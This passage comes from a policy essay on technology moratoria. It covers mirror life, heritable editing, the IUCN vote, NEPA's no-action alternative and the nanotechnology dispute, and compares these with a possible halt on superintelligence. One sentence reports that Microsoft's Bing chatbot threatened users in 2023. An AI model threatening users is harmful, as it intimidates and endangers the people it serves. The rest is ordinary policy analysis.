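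Many countries already forbid heritable genome editing. The survey of national laws that the WHO report relied on found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited it and none expressly permitted it. Apart from a third child from He Jiankui's experiment, nobody has confirmed any further births. A clinic could keep a birth secret, though, so the lack of confirmed births doesn't prove compliance.

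In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on inheritable gene editing. By then, start-ups were announcing plans to edit embryos. The companies behind the call treat existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage them too, so part of an industry had its own reasons to want a halt. Even Ali, who opposed a halt on deep-sea mining in *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, counted an earlier call for a moratorium on inheritable editing among the "meaningful" ones. He also approved when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity refused a moratorium on gene drives.

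### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, with every part reversed, does not exist, but Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might not be able to eat it. It could therefore spread like an invasive species, causing fatal infections in people, animals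 and plants. Most of the scientists had started out sceptical, and some had been working towards mirror life as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala was one of these, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. She and John Glass wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that calling for a ban "is not something that we do often or lightly".

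They defined the halt carefully. It would rule out research aimed at creating a mirror organism, and funders would say that they won't pay for such research. It would also rule out making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, since these would bring a mirror cell within reach. Work on individual mirror molecules would continue, because they may be useful as long-lasting drugs and can't reproduce. The halt would end only if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life did not pose extraordinary dangers. Researchers could look for some of that evidence without making the organism, for example by testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules. This avoids much of the problem with solar geoengineering, where small tests reveal only part of what people need to know.

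Adamala and colleagues also rejected the kind of safeguard that the US bioethics commission had discussed for algae. Making a mirror bacterium depend on several laboratory nutrients would make an accidental escape less likely, but it would not stop people who wanted to defeat the safeguard. Someone who had the bacterium could remove the nutrient dependence fairly easily, and others could copy the method and leave it out.

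Scientists responded quickly. By mid-2025 two of the paper's co-authors, writing for Think Global Health, knew of no remaining research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar that February. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reported that several American funders had said they would not support such work. The EU, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects as recently as 2019, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be working on one.

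This agreement is impressive, but it hasn't been tested much. Giving up something that nobody can make for at least a decade is a small sacrifice, especially as Adamala and colleagues expect most of its benefits to be achievable in other ways. The sacrifice will grow as the technology gets closer. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts, and that further progress could let more people attempt the whole organism. The two co-authors who wrote in Think Global Health thought scientific self-restraint was not enough and wanted it turned into durable policy. In 2026 governments were still at an early stage of doing so. At a Geneva debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), one adviser argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks.

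Some critics thought the warning was a distraction. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quoted a physician who called it "virtue signalling" and another critic who said it let scientists avoid the harder question of how to regulate gain-of-function research. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist, told the site that ordinary microbes carrying some mirror genes were a more immediate danger. The motives of the 38 people who issued the warning are hard to judge, but scientists will more readily agree to give up a distant project than one that currently pays their salaries.

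### A moratorium that lost narrowly

Biologists were much more divided over releasing engineered organisms into the wild. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, considered a draft motion, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), which described such engineering as irreversible. Before the vote, more than 100 scientists signed an open letter against ruling out gene editing, and more than 100 scientists and conservation experts signed another in favour of the moratorium.

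IUCN members narrowly voted down the moratorium motion, according to *Summary of the 2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues, 2025). *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), an article by GMWatch, which supported the moratorium, put the margin at one vote. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as "not approved" without giving a count, so the one-vote margin rests on GMWatch's account.

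The day before, members had adopted a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case. IUCN (2025) called it the first global policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation. Revive & Restore (2025), a group that promotes biotechnology in conservation, said 88% had voted for it. A working group had considered merging the two motions but kept them apart. When the moratorium came up, an Australian member argued that it contradicted decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity. After a long argument, members narrowly voted to end the debate, approved five amendments, and then rejected the amended motion.

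Members debated the moratorium, amended it and voted on it, so it was not dismissed early. They could hardly have thought the idea absurd, because in 2004 they had passed a resolution calling for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms. The main dispute was not about enforcement either. In the arguments Grist reported, opponents of synthetic biology said that releases were irreversible and that Indigenous communities had to consent to them, while a supporter hoped the technology would help protect wildlife. Grist also mentions a release of 16,000 modified mosquitoes that authorities shut down within a week. A government can evidently stop an open release that it knows about, although it cannot always recover the organisms.

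### Technologies that people held back without a moratorium

Formal moratoria are only part of the record. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger of three technologies that people slowed or didn't pursue even though they seemed very valuable:

- **Solar geoengineering** might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year for $1–10 billion. Activists and climate scientists have blocked most of the research.
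- **Nuclear power** has faced bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times more expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first covid trial of this kind came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In each case social norms did much to hold people back, usually together with enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked a fine, and doctors and scientists might also have refused to deal with it. Scientists had particular influence early on. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate researchers until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. A norm that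 depends on a small community can collapse quickly when a respected member stops observing it.

Slowing the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Plants at first got cheaper as companies built more of them, but from around 1970 regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them safely and cheaply. High costs then became another reason not to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, while opposing the experiments that might show whether it is. Entrenchment can evidently work in reverse, with a technology becoming easier to reject the longer people neglect it.

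AI Impacts acknowledges that although society as a whole might have gained trillions in these examples, it isn't clear that any company or government could have kept much of the money. This is the examples' main weakness, because it means that perhaps nobody was as tempted as the totals suggest. Evidence that people can hold a technology back also doesn't establish that they should, and some of this restraint looks like a mistake. AI Impacts calls public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and a month's delay to a covid vaccine led to many thousands of deaths.

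### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five halts that scientists or governments proposed or adopted, leaving out the IUCN motion because it failed.

| Halt | Who proposed it | Who had to stop | How visible the activity was | Commercial stakes | Exit condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists in the field | A few laboratories | Well known to colleagues | Small at the time | Agreed safety measures | Obeyed; mostly over in seven months |
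| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US officials | Holders of federal grants | High, since grants describe the work | Small | A new review policy | Obeyed; over in 38 months; a wider halt in 2025 |
| EU crop approvals, 1998–2004 | Five governments | Companies seeking approval | High | Large | Labelling and tracing rules | Effective; over in under six years; unlawful delay |
| Heritable editing, 2019 | Scientists and ethicists | Any capable clinic | Low | Small, but growing | A fixed term, then national conditions | Not adopted globally; widely illegal; no new births confirmed |
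| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists in the field | A few specialised laboratories | Moderate | Small | Compelling evidence of safety | No known work; not yet possible |

The three halts that took effect and have ended all had an exit condition that somebody could meet within a few years. This supports writing a realistic exit condition into any proposal, though the whaling pause showed that such a condition does not guarantee that a halt will end.

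Low commercial stakes also seem to help. The European halt is the only one here that held back a large existing business, and it worked because companies needed a government's permission to sell. But a young field usually has few laboratories, little commerce, and scientists who can reach each other easily, and the five cases in this table are too few to show which of these mattered most.

The cases are also a biased sample. People forget the calls for a halt that no one answered, but they remember Asilomar because it was dramatic and because its participants, who mostly thought it had gone well, kept writing about it. Successes can be overlooked too, since technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Few people know that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The share of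 successes in the table is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often moratoria succeed.

A few successful moratoria are enough to refute the general claim that moratoria do not work, even if they come from a biased sample. But famous cases help predict whether a particular moratorium would fail only to the extent that they resemble it.

### How far the cases resemble AI

AI resembles the successful cases in some ways. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they need scarce chips and enormous data centres, as Lord Goldsmith pointed out. If governments controlled access to the chips, they would have power over these companies similar to the power the NIH had over its grant-holders. As with mirror life, people, including some who work in the field, are asking for a halt to superintelligence before anyone is known to have made it.

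AI Impacts expects companies to be able to keep more of the value of AI than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as an example of their confidence. It also doubts that a taboo would work in a field where many people have already built careers. Government control over sales was enough for crops in Europe, but it would not be enough for an AI system that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

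A half-built nuclear plant is also easier to recognise than a data centre training an AI, which may look much like one updating a search engine. And a halt on AI might have to be more complete. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them would help. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, stopping half the developers might only delay it, and one developer who behaved like He Jiankui would matter far more than he did.

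None of these five halts had to restrain a rival state that saw a strategic advantage in continuing. The closest case is the Soviet weapons programme, which grew while scientists were agreeing on laboratory safety. Nuclear arms control is more relevant to rivalry between states, and its record is mixed. The biological cases therefore give little reason to dismiss Lord Markham's worry about secret rivals, but they do weaken the claim that moratoria generally fail.

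The most useful precedent for drafting an AI moratorium may be Adamala and colleagues' proposal to stop people from making a few key components of a mirror organism. Anyone who tried to build the organism would then still face several difficult and expensive steps. Chips and training runs above a certain size are plausible equivalents for superintelligence. But researchers can give up a complete mirror genome without losing much, whereas the AI models just short of superintelligence are the ones companies most want to sell.

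## Do institutions and interests explain early dismissal better than the stated reasons?

Companies want to sell advanced AI, and governments want the economic growth they expect from it, so both have reasons to oppose a halt even if it would be good policy. Having these interests doesn't make their objections wrong, but it might explain why officials often reject or omit a halt before comparing it with other options.

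The simplest rival explanation is that halts fail on their merits. The table sets it beside four others.

| Explanation | Why officials dismiss a halt | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | It is bad policy | Officials reconsider when the facts change |
| Interests | Powerful people would lose from it | Halts do worst where the most money is at stake |
| Procedure | Nobody has to consider it | Halts get a better hearing when rules require one |
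| Shared vision | Officials take the technology's future for granted | Countries with different visions react differently to the same accident |
| Timing | The political moment is wrong | The same proposal succeeds later without better evidence |

The timing explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his theory to earlier research that described organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems". Kingdon thought that problems, solutions and political moods develop largely separately, and that a proposal succeeds when somebody brings them together. On this view, a proposal for a halt can fail because it was made between crises, even if it was a good idea and nobody suppressed it.

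### How an option stays off the agenda

Political scientists used to look for power mainly in the decisions people made. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that powerful people can also confine decisions to "safe" issues. A nondecision occurs when prevailing values, accepted procedures, power relations or force stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. Officials who consider a halt and choose not to act have therefore made a decision, not a nondecision.

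In one of their examples, school administrators in a small American town had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that the town had rural values, made decisions unanimously and had few professionals among its leaders. Nobody had to refuse them. The political scientist Matthew Crenson later described something similar with industrial pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air, but East Chicago acted against it in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the subject.

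Although nobody can observe an event that didn't happen, Bachrach and Baratz argued that the theory is testable because a researcher can observe the grievance and the values and procedures that hold it back. Geoffrey Debnam's 1975 reply, *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that ordinary analysis of decisions could serve the same purpose, and that the concept of a nondecision confused covert control with a general bias in the system. The difference matters because exposing covert control might end it, whereas a general bias has no culprit to expose. To avoid counting every absent option as a nondecision, a researcher would have to find people who wanted a halt but saw no point in asking for one. Lord Hunt and his allies did ask, so the concept doesn't fit the British dispute over superintelligence very well.

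Once somebody has raised an issue, opponents need other ways to keep it off the agenda. In 1997 Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross called this agenda denial and described three strategies: avoidance, attack and redefinition. Officials can avoid a question by answering a different one, as Baroness Lloyd did when she talked about testing. Opponents can also attack the evidence. *The science of spin* lists the tobacco, coal and sugar industries and the pesticide maker Syngenta among those that attacked studies for design flaws that barely affected the results. Or opponents can redefine the proposal, for example by describing a plan to make AI safer as a plan to let China win.

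Some studies are badly flawed, and China might really gain from a moratorium, so people can raise these objections honestly. To show that an opponent is denying an issue a hearing, a critic needs evidence of a double standard, such as a company criticizing small samples only in studies it dislikes.

Andy Stirling distinguishes appraisals that "close down" a choice, by giving officials a single recommendation, from those that "open up" a choice, by showing how the ranking of several options depends on people's values and assumptions. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling 2012) uses crops as an example. A regulator who asks whether a genetically modified seed is safe enough will learn about that seed. If she asks what would be best for farmers, she also has to consider conventional breeding guided by genetic markers, or breeding programmes run partly by farmers.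 Large seed companies have less interest in these because they are harder to patent. Stirling does not think that consulting the public is enough to open up a choice. He argued in *“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”* that officials can steer a public consultation as easily as an expert analysis.

Shared visions of the future may limit the options even if nobody intends them to. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of the United States and South Korea, the futures that each society collectively pictured and tried to reach through technology. The US government presented itself as a responsible regulator that would contain nuclear power, a potentially runaway technology. In South Korea, nuclear power stood for national development. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions produced very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island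 and Chernobyl. But the countries differed in more than their visions, since South Korea also had little fuel of its own and was under authoritarian rule in 1979.

Smallman's *'Nothing to do with the science'* (2020) draws on interviews with British policymakers and finds an imaginary of "science to the rescue" among them. She argues that it shapes how they hear the public and whose expertise they regard as legitimate. An official with this outlook could sincerely reject a moratorium, without any pressure from industry, because the proposal seems to come from people who don't understand the science.

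### Who asks the question and who answers it

Terms of reference can exclude a halt by covering only how to develop a technology, not whether to develop it. Levidow (2022) studied public exercises that assessed farm biotechnology. The organisers separated biotechnology from its alternatives, and scientific questions from policy questions, although some participants challenged these boundaries. He concluded that the exercises had helped to hold governments accountable for their regulatory criteria, but not for their choice of which innovations to pursue.

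Two earlier cases fit this explanation. The EU's geoengineering advisers, who had fairly open terms of reference, recommended a moratorium, and the US bioethics commission, whose terms stressed the benefits of synthetic biology, rejected one. But the two technologies differ so much that both groups might have reached the same conclusions even if their terms had been swapped.

A body that both promotes and regulates a technology has an obvious reason not to ask whether to stop it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both. In the early 1970s it was developing breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, and a group of scientists sued to make it assess the environmental effects of the whole programme. The commission replied that the programme was too remote and speculative to assess. In 1973 a federal appeals court ordered the assessment anyway, partly because the money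 already going into the programme could rule out alternatives before anyone had studied them. The court therefore put the burden of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early and the technology is hard to change later, on the developer.

Congress split up the commission the next year and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the new regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Its independence may have helped, but the accident would have given any regulator new evidence. The British government set up its AI testing institute inside the department responsible for promoting the AI industry.

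Advisers who come from a field may be reluctant to stop it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which performance-related values vastly outnumbered user rights and ethical principles. They also say that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A prominent article calling for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" AI policy did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

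These ties are a good reason to check the advice, but they don't refute it. The calls for halts on gene splicing and mirror life also came from scientists in those fields. They understood the dangers better than outsiders did, and the mirror-life scientists had little to lose yet. How much advisers would lose from a halt may therefore predict their advice better than whether they work in the field.

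Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's explanation of why industries tend to get the regulation they want. A few firms each have far more at stake than any of the millions of voters, so the firms work harder to influence the rules. They also have expertise that officials need, and people move between jobs in industry and government. When the US government asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership and warned that state laws could hurt American competitiveness. Google called for federal rules that would override state laws on the most advanced models.

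These submissions show what the companies wanted, but not that the lobbying caused the government's policy, since the administration had already promised to remove barriers to AI. The submissions also concerned ordinary regulation rather than a halt. Lobbyists have had less need to oppose a halt, because governments have seldom come close to adopting one.

### Proof that would arrive too late

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill, saying that policy had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Some of the state's members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but such evidence is hard to get before any casualties occur.

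Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. An unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth.

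Casper and colleagues add that industries have exploited such gaps. Companies fighting rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change all insisted that governments needed more evidence before acting. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed statements urging patience, about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024, and invite readers to guess the subject of each.

The statements do sound alike, but people who urged patience about alarms that turned out to be false presumably sounded the same. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks. By 1965 many studies had linked smoking to cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence, whereas sceptics about superintelligence say that the evidence doesn't exist yet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted in the paper, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are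 meaningless because there are no past data to check them against.

Casper and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, external risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

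A moratorium is about as substantive as a rule can be, so their argument supports compulsory reporting much better than it supports a halt. Proponents of a halt still need to argue that the harm would be irreversible. However, the distinction suggests a way to test an official's sincerity. Someone who rejects a halt only for lack of evidence should welcome undemanding rules that would supply it. The British government opposed both a ban on superintelligence and compulsory independent testing, which counts against the view that missing evidence was the main problem. The government could reply that it opposed compulsory testing because it feared losing access to American models.

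### The fear of losing a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that politicians who talk this way present a choice with several reasonable answers as a question of national survival. By his account, the United States rejects a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress, so each government can cite the other's position to justify its own.

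Abiri thinks the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He has good evidence against the first assumption. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Developers learn from openly released models, researchers change jobs, and the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly.

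Abiri's argument against the second assumption doesn't apply to a moratorium. He says well-designed rules often help innovation, and much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Disclosure rules or safety tests may help innovation, but a halt is meant to slow developers down. Abiri wants better regulation rather than a halt.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the standard reply in written testimony to the Senate in 2023, saying that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The strongest version of this reply uses Abiri's own evidence. If rivals can close a gap in months, a country that stops alone for a year could fall behind. A lead of a few months could also be decisive if AI speeds up AI research, as METR thinks it already does at Anthropic. But catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so rivals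 who rely on copying the leader might slow down when the leader stops. Nobody knows by how much, and this probably matters more to the case for stopping alone than anything else in the dispute. A verified halt on both sides would avoid most of the problem.

China's rules suggest that governments apply the race argument selectively. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in 2023, a change Abiri links to the race. But it kept security assessments, a register of algorithms and strict political controls on content. A government that thinks it is in a race will evidently still accept some delay for a purpose it cares about. When officials say their country can't slow down for safety, their claim may therefore partly reflect how much they value safety.

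### Rules that put stopping on the list

Some procedures require officials to consider stopping, whatever their interests. The best-known is the no-action alternative in US environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to assess major actions that would significantly affect the environment and compare them with alternatives. Regulations from 1978 required full assessments to include the option of taking no action.

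In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind those regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew them from 11 April, and the Council's final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the withdrawal the following January. In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded over 80% of its own environmental review regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), and moved its procedures into a handbook.

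Agencies must still consider a no-action alternative, because Congress wrote it into the law in 2023. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) sets out the current requirement that agencies study a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the purpose of the proposal, including an analysis of "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" it. This wording directs agencies' attention to the harm that doing nothing might cause. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2025, lower courts have also generally deferred to agencies about how much review a project needs, according to the National Law Review.

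Even before these changes, the law never required an agency to choose the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program says the process has improved agencies' decisions in many instances by bringing out information about a project's design and its alternatives. This is better evidence that the process improves projects than that it leads agencies to cancel them.

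Agencies can also define a project's purpose so narrowly that stopping it has no chance of being chosen. *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* explains that agencies need not evaluate an alternative that fails to meet the declared purpose. When an air-freight company wanted to expand the airport at Toledo, Ohio, the aviation authority said that part of its purpose was to help establish air-cargo hubs. It studied only two options in depth, expanding the airport and doing nothing. Doing nothing would not help establish a hub, and it served mainly as a baseline for measuring the effects of expansion. A federal appeals court upheld this choice of alternatives in 1991.

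The law also wouldn't cover much of AI development, since a company training a model with its own money usually needs no federal approval. A similar rule for AI would have to apply to government strategies and subsidies, or to a new licensing system.

Multicriteria mapping, which Stirling helped to develop, addresses the narrow-purpose problem by letting participants add options and choose their own criteria. Each participant scores every option under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions and weights the criteria. The researchers publish everyone's rankings side by side without forcing a consensus. An early British study used the method to compare genetically modified oilseed rape with organic and conventional farming.

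In an invented example based on the algae ponds from the synthetic biology debate, an engineer and an ecologist agree on all the scores out of 100 but weight them differently. The engineer gives fuel 70% of the weight and river safety 30%, while the ecologist gives fuel 20% and river safety 80%.

| Option | Fuel | River safety | Engineer's total | Ecologist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ponds | 80–90 | 10–70 | 59–84 | 24–74 |
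| Closed tanks | 40–60 | 70–90 | 49–69 | 64–84 |
| No algae fuel for five years | 0–10 | 90–100 | 27–37 | 72–82 |

The engineer ranks the halt last under either set of assumptions. The ecologist ranks it first under pessimistic assumptions but narrowly prefers closed tanks under optimistic ones. Averaging their totals would put closed tanks first and hide why they disagree. The map shows that the two disagree about what matters, and that better evidence about the tanks could change the ecologist's mind but probably not the engineer's.

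Stirling expects officials who use such maps to keep making political choices, but more openly, because they can no longer claim that science determined the answer. That is plausible, but they wouldn't necessarily choose a halt more often. Carvão and colleagues built a similar tool for AI policy, which scores proposals on five goals, such as national security and civil rights, without identifying the best one. It scores written policies, so it can't show that nobody has drafted a halt.

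### What would separate the explanations

Private records would be the most direct evidence, because they can show whether people believed what they said in public. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but he was describing a strategy he had used. The AI industry has left fewer such records. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, captured by a photographer, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook had therefore prepared to use this argument against competition law, though Zuckerberg may have believed it.

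Researchers could also compare how people with different interests respond to the same proposal. In one small example, the January debate in the Lords, the ten peers who spoke before the minister had no department to defend, yet half of them opposed a moratorium or thought it unworkable. This counts against the idea that only a ministry's interests stop moratoria from being considered. It counts less against the theory of shared visions, since peers may have the same idea of progress as officials.

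Ministers opposed a halt throughout, even though they changed their main reason between January and December. If merit explained the government's position, the position should have depended on the reasons given for it. Their constant opposition fits the explanations based on interests and shared vision rather well, although a government can have several good reasons and mention whichever suits the occasion.

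The changes to American environmental law offer a better test of the effect of procedure. Researchers could compare how often agencies chose no action, or abandoned a project during review, before and after April 2025. They would have to separate the effect of the missing regulations from the effects of the Supreme Court's ruling and an administration that wants faster approvals. A cleaner test would be an experiment in which governments give several panels the same evidence about a technology, tell only some of them to assess a halt, and compare how many panels in each group recommend one.

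The evidence so far from Toledo, farm biotechnology and the Lords suggests that procedure and interests better explain why officials give proposed halts so little scrutiny than why those proposals lose when people do examine them. The IUCN's narrow vote against a moratorium on engineering wild species, for instance, looks more like a real disagreement about conservation than suppression.

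## What followed when the nanotechnology moratorium was rejected?

Campaigners first called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles in 2002, when companies were already putting them in sunscreens, paints and fabrics. Nanoparticles are usually defined as particles less than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Britain's leading scientific bodies rejected the proposal in 2004, so there are now more than twenty years of evidence about what officials did instead.

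### What the ETC Group asked for

The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, had already fought genetically modified crops. In *No Small Matter!* (2002), it called on the heads of state about to meet in Johannesburg to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and to start a global process for evaluating the technology. It did not ask for a halt to laboratory research.

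The main reason for the proposed moratorium was that hardly anyone had checked whether nanoparticles were safe. In March 2002, researchers from Rice University had told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles built up in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. One of the researchers, Mark Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of pure carbon, might be "the next asbestos". They are long and needle-like, like asbestos fibres. Wiesner thought they posed little threat for the moment because they clump together, but other researchers were looking for ways to separate them.

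ETC also objected that regulators ignored particle size. The US Food and Drug Administration had treated the tiny titanium dioxide particles in transparent sunscreens as a grade of the white powder it had already reviewed, not as a new ingredient. But size changes how a material behaves. A sphere's surface area per unit of volume is inversely proportional to its diameter, so a gram of 10-nanometre particles has 100 times as much surface as a gram of one-micrometre particles. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, so a catalyst ground to the smaller size is about 100 times more reactive.

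ETC changed its demand in *No Small Matter II* (2003), calling for an immediate moratorium on using synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and asking governments to "urgently consider" extending it to products that people absorb through the skin, lungs or gut. It said it had already called for a halt in laboratories in 2002, but that year's text mentions only commercial production.

The new version was harder to defend. Critics asked how anyone could show that nanoparticles were safe if laboratories couldn't test them. ETC replied that the halt "need not be long-lasting", because researchers could quickly agree on safe working practices, governments could adopt them, and work could resume. This exit condition was realistic and much like the one that ended the recombinant DNA moratorium. But the new version protected laboratory workers first, and would have left the untested sunscreens that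 ETC complained about at length on sale until governments had considered the matter.

The evidence at the time gave reason for concern but was inconclusive. ETC described three studies in which researchers put nanotubes into the lungs of rodents. A team in Warsaw found no likely health risk. A NASA team found the tubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis, while a DuPont team found them less toxic than quartz, with effects that seemed to fade. None of the teams looked beyond 90 days or at any organ except the lungs.

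### A rejection with conditions attached

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had already declared that it raised no particular problems for society. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group was suspicious of the study and wrote for Corporate Watch (2004) that Sainsbury wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. The scientists did not declare it safe.

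The academies' task was to identify areas where the government should consider more regulation. Their terms of reference did not mention a halt, but the academies considered one. They published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, in July 2004.

They treated risk as a combination of hazard (how much harm a material can do) and exposure (how much of it reaches people or wildlife). Nanotubes fixed inside a tennis racket might be hazardous, but the player doesn't breathe them in, whereas free particles in a spray or sunscreen reach the body directly. This was a good argument against halting all nanomaterials, since many of them involved no exposure.

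The method's weakness was that nobody had good figures for hazard or exposure. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the working group, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) having to "rack our brains" about possible hazards. The group settled on two analogies, asbestos for nanotubes and air pollution for rounder particles. Its physicists separately used first principles to dismiss "grey goo", the popular fear that self-replicating machines would consume the planet.

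The academies thought existing British and European regulation was broad enough to cope with nanotechnology in general, but they found a gap in the rules on chemicals. Ann Dowling, who chaired the working group, said that nanoparticles had different properties from the same chemical in larger form but that producing them "does not trigger additional testing", as Kalaugher (2004) reported in *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology*.

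The academies saw no case for a moratorium on either laboratory work or commercial production, provided there was suitable regulation and research of the kind they were recommending. That condition made their rejection depend on a forecast about what the government would do next.

Some of the academies' recommendations were close to a partial halt. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), a progress review published two years later, reprinted the full list. The academies wanted the government to prohibit the use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land and water until research had shown that the likely benefits outweighed the risks, which amounted to a conditional moratorium. They also wanted a scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients fully before companies could use them in consumer products. For ingredients awaiting assessment, this would have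 worked much like the halt ETC had proposed in 2002.

The ETC Group claimed in its first response, *UK Report: More Hits than Misses on Nanotech* (2004), that the academies had vindicated its concerns. In a longer statement the next day (2004), it noted that the academies had considered and rejected its proposed moratorium. It also complained that they had dismissed self-replication too quickly, since biologists and nanotechnologists were already building hybrid machines and organisms.

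### The government keeps the rejection and drops the conditions

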